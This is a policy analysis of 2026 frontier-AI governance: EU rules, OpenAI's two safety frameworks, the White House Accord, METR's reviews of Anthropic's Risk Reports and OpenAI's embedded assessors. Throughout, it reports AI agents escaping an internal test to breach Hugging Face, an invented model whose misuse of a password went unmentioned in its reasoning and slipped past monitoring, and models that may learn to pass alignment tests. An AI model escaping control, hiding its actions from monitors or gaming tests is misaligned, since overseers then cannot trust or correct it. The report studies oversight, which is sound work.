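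The safety and security chapter is more specific about internal responsibility than either state law. Companies must allocate four jobs: overseeing risk management, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the process works. These are divided among the board or another independent body, the executives, the operating teams and any internal or external auditors. This closely resembles the three lines of defence that banks use.

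The code also describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be adequate. A board committee or similar independent body oversees the risk. Executives in charge of research and products are responsible for the risk that their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or product development. This condition would be difficult for a company whose safety teams report to an executive responsible for research, as OpenAI's have since July.

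OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU, but doesn't name an executive responsible for monitoring. A subsidiary's board doesn't normally control its parent's release schedule. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, sees material updates to the framework "for oversight".

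The EU's is the only one of the four enforcement arrangements that explicitly lets a public authority take a model off sale. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so this power helps only after a model has gone on sale. The Commission's fines are also large enough for a chief executive to take into account. A 3% fine would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover.

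### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

About a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI faced its first public accusation of breaking it. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first to reach the High level for hacking in the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework calls for safeguards against a highly capable model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

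OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when strong hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It concluded that the model lacked this ability based on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

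The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence, because a company that interprets its own rule in the launch documents has an incentive to choose the reading that allows the launch. The Safety Advisory Group's involvement offers some protection, though the chief executive appoints its members.

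No authority has publicly settled the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said in February that the rule didn't look ambiguous to him. In September he co-signed Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI, which still described the breach only as something "some have claimed" and reported no fine or finding.

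### A second framework at OpenAI

Three months after that dispute began, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. Not For Private Gain calls it "a watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework*. The two texts partly support that description.

The newer document covers more dangers, adding nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation of the public, and loss of control over a model. It also lowers the threshold for severe harm from thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the figures in SB 53.

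But it commits OpenAI to do less. It describes a third tier of hacking ability in nearly the same terms as the older framework's Critical level, but it doesn't require OpenAI to halt development, as the older framework did, or to adopt any particular safeguard. It rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't define those levels.

Several other duties are weaker in the newer framework. The Safety Advisory Group rules on thresholds and safeguards under the older framework, but under the newer one it only contributes recommendations to the company's written justification, "as available and appropriate". OpenAI "may solicit" help from outside experts, whereas the older framework commits it to work with them under certain conditions. The newer framework applies to internal models only "in some cases", and then only to the risk that they circumvent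 oversight.

One improvement is the added requirement that the written justification for accepting a risk include foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". Any company could adopt this rule. Under it, a leader who approved the invented model Heron would have to write down in advance what should reopen the decision.

On the day it published the new framework, OpenAI explained that the *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework applies "relevant parts" of it to specific legal obligations. According to the new framework, the older one also uses different definitions of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on the laws' computing thresholds. This doesn't explain why OpenAI left the promise to halt development out of the new framework, though it is reasonable to keep legal definitions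 out of a research policy.

OpenAI's framework now makes fewer promises, most likely because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework and lawyers therefore advise putting as little as possible into it. OpenAI hasn't said this. Anthropic took a similar approach in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary document. If OpenAI repeated the GPT-5.3-Codex release today, critics would have far fewer promises to check it against.

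OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* still has some legal force. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would risk breaking the law if it claimed to follow the framework while knowingly ignoring it. The new document also refers to an appendix of the old one for details of who decides on releases. A court might have to rule on whether that reference makes the appendix binding.

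Lawmakers could respond by prescribing some minimum content for companies' legal frameworks, such as a named decision-maker and a rule for stopping development, so that a company gains nothing by promising less than its rivals. New York's new office may be able to do this by regulation. This would be better than treating every safety policy that a company says it follows as part of its legal framework, which would probably lead companies to publish less.

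### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of what companies that train and deploy frontier models should do. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

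Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees all of this and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

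The structure is sound. Its main flaw is that the auditor has to judge only whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully report that Heron's extra monitoring was operating as intended even if the monitoring missed the password use, which the model's written reasoning never mentioned. The auditor also needs to say whether the controls are good enough for the risk.

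The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration in early December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. By that date, the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

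Auditors will start work a month before the standards are due, so a committee that meets in mid-January may have nothing to measure compliance against. The standards also come from the companies themselves. The Accord doesn't define "independent", so it is unclear whether OpenAI could use its Safety and Security Committee, whose members have mostly also been company directors.

The Accord gives no one the power to stop a release. The committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", but a company can do this after launch. Management doesn't have to tell the committee about a launch beforehand or wait for its view. The Accord also has no penalty, supervising agency or certification process, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and no common testing method.

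### The case for self-policing, and the case against

Supporters argue that the companies know their systems better than any regulator does. A detailed technical rule could be obsolete within months, but an auditor can adapt its tests to each new model. The National Law Review makes this argument for independent assessment, noting that such assessment is already routine in finance and health care. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the multiple layers of audits should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology will work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

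The more persuasive argument for the Accord is its speed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the act won't take effect until a year and a half later, while the Accord's first deadline falls three months after the signing. The Accord also calls for several rivals to do the same thing at once, which a company needs if it fears losing ground by acting alone.

But the signatories can't easily tell whether their rivals are complying, and there is no penalty for those that aren't. Trump called the text "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported safety advocates' reply that this isn't the same as enforceable. The Accord also contains no commitment to delay anything. The three companies in the earlier example would all be safer if each waited a month, but every one of them could satisfy all four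 layers and still launch on the first day.

AI Central's critical blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the Accord's terms fall short of what its signatories had been demanding in public that same month. It also suggests that the large companies want Congress to turn their existing practices into law, leaving smaller rivals to pay for new ones. Its claim that every signatory already had all four layers is doubtful, since Alphabet has announced no independent safety committee of its board. The Accord may therefore require something new of Google, at least. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the Accord, called it only "a start".

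The Accord could still have some legal effect, because a broken public promise can be evidence of deception. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled its customers and the public. A signatory that announces an independent auditor and then restricts what the auditor can see might face a similar claim.

The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a new federal task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, or by about the start of February 2027. If Congress codifies the four layers, it should also require management to notify the board committee before each major release or internal deployment, and give the committee the power to stop it.

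## How outsiders can check whether the arrangement works

By the end of January 2027, a company that signed the White House Accord may be able to announce that an independent board committee has met to review its safety controls. Outsiders would learn from this that the committee exists, but evidence on whether it followed its own procedure or changed any decision is much harder to get.

In the invented case of the Heron model, the advisory group existed and followed its procedure, but the chief executive rejected its advice. An outsider who confirmed only the first two facts would have thought well of the company.

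### What an observer can look at

Confirming that a safety body exists is the easiest check and the least informative. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of corporate structure for the AI Now Institute, compares the stated missions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all promise to benefit humanity in nearly the same words. Yet a committee can halt a release at OpenAI, trustees can replace some directors at Anthropic, and Google has announced no body with either power.

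The table lists the main kinds of evidence. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

| Evidence | Who can get it | Does the body exist? | Did it follow its procedure? | Did it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policies and charters | Anyone | Usually settles it | No help | No help |
| System cards and Risk Reports | Anyone, with redactions; some staff and officials see more | Often | Only the tests and reviews the company chose to describe | Seldom |
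| Minutes and committee papers | Directors, regulators with a subpoena, stockholders who win access | Yes | The best evidence | Yes, if they include management's original proposal |
| Regulators' meetings with the company | The regulator | Yes | Partly, since the company prepares the answers | Partly |
| Court testimony | The parties, and the public if it comes out in open court | Yes | Yes, on the points lawyers ask about | Yes, but often without names or dates |
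| Outside reviewers' findings | The reviewers and the company; the public gets an edited version | Yes | Only if the terms cover governance | Only if reviewers see decisions as well as tests |
| Staff accounts | Journalists, officials and anyone who reads them | Yes | Yes, from one person's position | Sometimes, but confidentiality duties hide the details |

System cards are weak evidence on the last question because companies publish them with the models they release, and a model that leaders held back usually gets no card.

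Shareholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect its board minutes for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Blue Bell's shareholders used this right to find that the minutes didn't mention listeria. Since 19 November, anyone who buys a share in Anthropic can make such a request, though the company can resist it and a court may have to decide.

To show that a body changed a decision, an observer needs to know what management proposed before the review and what the company did afterwards. A committee that approved 40 launches out of 40 may be a rubber stamp, or teams may fix problems beforehand because it has a reputation for refusing. The first draft of each proposal, with its date and conditions, would help to tell these apart. If teams often moved dates or added safeguards between the draft and the meeting, the committee is probably having an effect that doesn't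 show in its votes.

### Twenty commitments, graded from outside

Outsiders can check OpenAI against an unusually good list, the 20 commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before letting it restructure. In September 2026 the Not For Private Gain campaign graded each one from public evidence. The graders work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, which had opposed the restructuring. But in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal.

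| Grade | Number | Examples | What the grade rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the foundation's power over directors; the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release | Public facts, and one witness's testimony |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee chair's right to observe company board meetings; regular meetings with the attorneys general; yearly training for directors on both boards | No sign of a breach |
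| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; staff and resources for the foundation; a majority of independent directors | Safety incidents, missing staff, directors' business ties |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | Steps OpenAI has taken, and lawsuits calling them inadequate |
| Uncertain | 1 | Three company board committees made up of independent directors | No public confirmation that they exist |
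| To be determined | 2 | A second director who sits only on the foundation's board; the first annual report on the mission | Deadlines in late October |

Only five commitments, a quarter of the total, earned a firm pass. Four of them concern stable facts that outsiders can look up, such as where the headquarters are and whether the company's charter is still on its website. The fifth is the committee's power to halt releases, which the graders could confirm only because Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Without that testimony, they would probably have graded it as a presumption, as they did eight other commitments.

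Presuming that a promise is being kept because no breach has come to light is more reasonable for some promises than for others, even when they get the same grade. Suppose an observer starts out 90% confident that OpenAI is keeping a promise. If a breach would become public four times in five, as a merger without the foundation's approval might, a year without news of one should raise that confidence to about 98%. If a breach would become public only one time in 20, as with a director who skips the yearly training, the observer's confidence should stay at about 90%.

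The three potential breaches depend more on judgement. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach made the graders doubt that OpenAI follows the mission-only rule. But an incident can't establish directors' motives, since people who think only about the mission can still make a bad decision. OpenAI meets a narrow definition of independence, as only one director, Sam Altman, works for the company. But the graders marked it down because most directors have other ties to its business, such as running a company that is a significant customer.

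A lenient grader who accepted every presumption and the narrow definition of independence would pass 14 of the 20 commitments, while a strict grader who wanted proof would pass five. The public can't see eight of the nine commitments that the two graders would score differently, so the score depends more on what OpenAI discloses than on how it behaves.

Two items have come due since. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website hostile to the company, accepts that this met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, though it complains that just two of the foundation's 11 directors sit only on that board. Since a critic concedes that the promise was kept, an observer can reasonably move it to "compliant", bringing that total to six.

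OpenAI promised to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, counting from the restructuring, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

A good report would remove many of the presumptions. Not For Private Gain asks for the contract that defines the committee's approval right, since OpenAI has revealed nothing about it, including whether it is still in place. It also asks for figures on the committee's staff and funding, which readers could track from year to year. Another request concerns the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter is online, so the commitment to publish it counts as met, but OpenAI has given little sign of how it would carry out the promise.

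California's attorney general doesn't have to wait for the report, because the agreement allows the attorney general to hire experts at the foundation's expense. One expert with the training records, the support contract and the committee chair's meeting invitations could quickly settle several of the eight presumptions, and could publish the answers without revealing anything about a model.

### What METR found at Anthropic

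Outside reviewers can read papers that the public can't, and METR has reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The review most directly relevant to safeguards, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026), examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' wishes.

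METR had modest access, working only from the internal version of the report, and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. After Anthropic gave feedback, METR made small changes to the wording and improved a method, but did not change any conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but METR's reasons should worry a director. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be capable of much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. METR relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on their alignment training or the safeguards. Limited ability will no longer be a reassurance when a stronger model arrives, whereas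 good safeguards might still work.

The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring without being able to tell.

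METR had much better access for its next review, which covered AI that speeds up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. Deciding when a model has crossed a threshold is one of the main judgements a safety framework leaves to the company, and METR, though well informed, wasn't sure that Anthropic had got it right.

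Both reviews came too late to influence the use of the models they covered. METR published the second one on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic released its next models four days later.

An earlier review may have led Anthropic to revise a document. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the argument didn't adequately support this claim. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public text as the two had discussed. Improving the argument for a decision is a real effect, but a smaller one than changing the decision, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

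Better access wouldn't solve every problem. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, argues that auditors have little to audit yet. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass that test. A reviewer can therefore be more confident that a company's argument is weak than that its conclusion is true.

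METR tested the argument in the Risk Report, not how the people who approved it reached their decision. Outsiders therefore can't learn from its reviews whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the internal critics' objections before approving the report.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its models, systems and staff, could in principle check whether the arrangement works. Altman pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic made a similar promise. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

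| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, flagged behaviour, some researchers | It can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its actions, monitoring records | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
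| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, safety case documents | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models in training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, covers the computing costs and pays no fee. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

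The best term is that the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. This gives the committee's part-time members a source of information that doesn't pass through the chief executive, which matters more for their oversight than anything the public will read.

These terms are better than those METR and Redwood Research accepted for a pilot in July and August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, and OpenAI accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they hadn't verified that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses they found.

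The assessors' access still falls well short of what Altman pledged. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. An employee who wants to say that a review was a sham is unlikely to accept that condition.

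The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn see the arrangement as a retreat. Mikita Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week, after Altman had already promised far more. He asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, and writes that nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, which is a reasonable fear when the same few organisations review several laboratories. That risk would justify screening evaluators and keeping their devices on site, which OpenAI already does. It is a weaker reason to stop evaluators who have passed the screening from reading Slack.

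The critics are right if "employee-level" has its plain meaning. It should become clearer in 2027 whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is working up to it.

The narrow scope matters more for anyone judging how leaders decide. The four assessments test claims about models, and Mowshowitz notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face breach as an example, but the agreed work doesn't include that. The closest thing to a check on decisions is a follow-up of about eight weeks that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027. It would include information on how test results feed into release decisions.

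Someone assessing a company's governance rather than its models could sensibly start by sampling past decisions. For each one, they would look for the written case, the recommendation, any dissent and the signature, and check that all of these came before the launch or restart they were supposed to govern. If one decision in ten skipped the procedure, a sample of ten would include at least one lapse about 65% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 96% of the time. The assessor should draw the sample from release logs and computing records, because a skipped review leaves no file in the safety team's folder.

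OpenAI's existing principles for outside assessors don't fit this kind of work very well. They include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is standard practice for software flaws, because publishing too early helps attackers. But if assessors find that nobody told the committee about an escaped agent, the company can't patch that in the same way, and a delay would mainly give it time to prepare its response.

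### What California's lawsuit could bring out

A court can compel a company to answer questions that no assessor's contract covers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026. The complaint alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed, exploitable environment without proper oversight, which made the breach of Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls.

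CBS News reported that OpenAI objected to being singled out and said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned behaviour since the breach.

It is hard to prove much about a company's culture from a list of incidents. Bonta counts 80, but that number partly depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched its records. How leaders acted when they learned of a problem would be evidence about culture, but the public record doesn't show whether any executive heard of the June alert before the hacking tests restarted.

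Both sides in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial. California's lawyers could ask for the messages that on-call staff exchanged on 27 June, the name of whoever approved the restart on 7 July, and everything the Safety and Security Committee received between late May and the breach. The New York Times reported that executives told worried employees that the release schedule took priority over monitoring, and the lawyers could ask which executives said this. The answers would show whether the warnings stopped with junior staff or reached people who chose to carry on, which matters because the two failures need quite different remedies.

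Musk's case against OpenAI shows how much a lawsuit can reveal. Besides Kolter and Mira Murati, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, gave testimony. He described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. That description is odd, because a committee of the foundation can halt a release. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the case also revealed that Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. Outsiders couldn't have learned either fact from a published policy.

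Testimony has gaps because witnesses answer only what lawyers ask. Musk's lawyers were arguing about OpenAI's nonprofit origins, so they had little reason to press Kolter for details about the delays. California's lawyers have more reason to ask, but Musk sued in August 2024 and Kolter did not testify until May 2026. At that pace, California's witnesses would testify in about August 2028. A judge may seal commercially sensitive documents, and a settlement could end the case before anyone testifies, although California could make publication of the key records a condition of settling.

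The lawsuit may even reduce what the state learns while the case is pending. Under the restructuring agreement, OpenAI's leaders have to meet the attorney general's office regularly. Now that the same office is suing them, their lawyers will probably vet whatever they say there. Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so staff can contact his office without going through the lawyers, and SB 53 protects some who do.

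Officials' statements need checking too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* summarizes the coalition's demand and describes the breach as involving an experimental model that OpenAI had "released". The agents were actually in an internal test.

### Reading the scorecards

Most people will never read a complaint or a METR review and will rely on someone else's grades. The best known are in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In its 2025 editions, a panel of outside experts gave each company letter grades in six areas, using public documents and an optional company questionnaire. The governance grade covered the company's legal structure and its whistleblowing arrangements. The Summer 2026 edition addressed how companies make decisions in at least one place, its advice to OpenAI about overriding the Safety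 Advisory Group.

The Index is useful for checking what a company's rules allow, but much less useful for checking how leaders use them. A chief executive who has never overridden the advisory group would lose the same marks for having that power as one who overrides it every month. The Index is also slow to reflect when a body weakens without a change to its charter, as with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose directors lost their board majority for months because one seat was empty.

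Academics at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added indicators on subjects such as how companies monitor the use of their models. The researchers asked each company for a report, but some important companies didn't send one. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14 points out of 100 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A high score means that a company has disclosed more for others to check, but it doesn't mean that anyone has checked it.

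Campaigners' scorecards need the most care, because grades that seem to conflict can both be right. *OpenAI Report Card* faults the company for dropping references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. *Not For Private Gain* marks OpenAI compliant on its promise to keep the mission unchanged, because the company has announced no change since. The first grade covers the mission's wording before the deal, and the second covers what has happened afterwards.

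The same site also gets dates wrong. It has OpenAI dissolving its Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face incident. The Financial Times dated that to the end of July, after the breach, and OpenAI denies disbanding the team. The site lists four safety teams as dissolved since the restructuring, but one of them, Superalignment, closed in May 2024, more than a year before it. The rest of the card may still be right, but these mistakes are a reason to use a scorecard as an index to the evidence and to check the source behind any grade that would change one's mind.

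Staff accounts can help test a company's grade. A transparency index would give OpenAI credit for publishing the Astra system card. According to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson was the card's lead writer. A count of disclosures would not capture Robinson's reasons for resigning.

Outsiders can cross-check less about Google DeepMind than about OpenAI, whose executives have testified in court and whose promises to two attorneys general are public. The grades for Google are based mostly on the company's own documents.

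Graders could make their scorecards better reflect real decisions by asking each company for a few figures every year: how many launches and large training runs went to the safety body, how many it delayed or altered, the longest delay, and how often the chief executive departed from its advice. None of these figures would reveal a trade secret or identify a model. If a company refused, graders could mark it down, as they already do for an unpublished whistleblowing policy.
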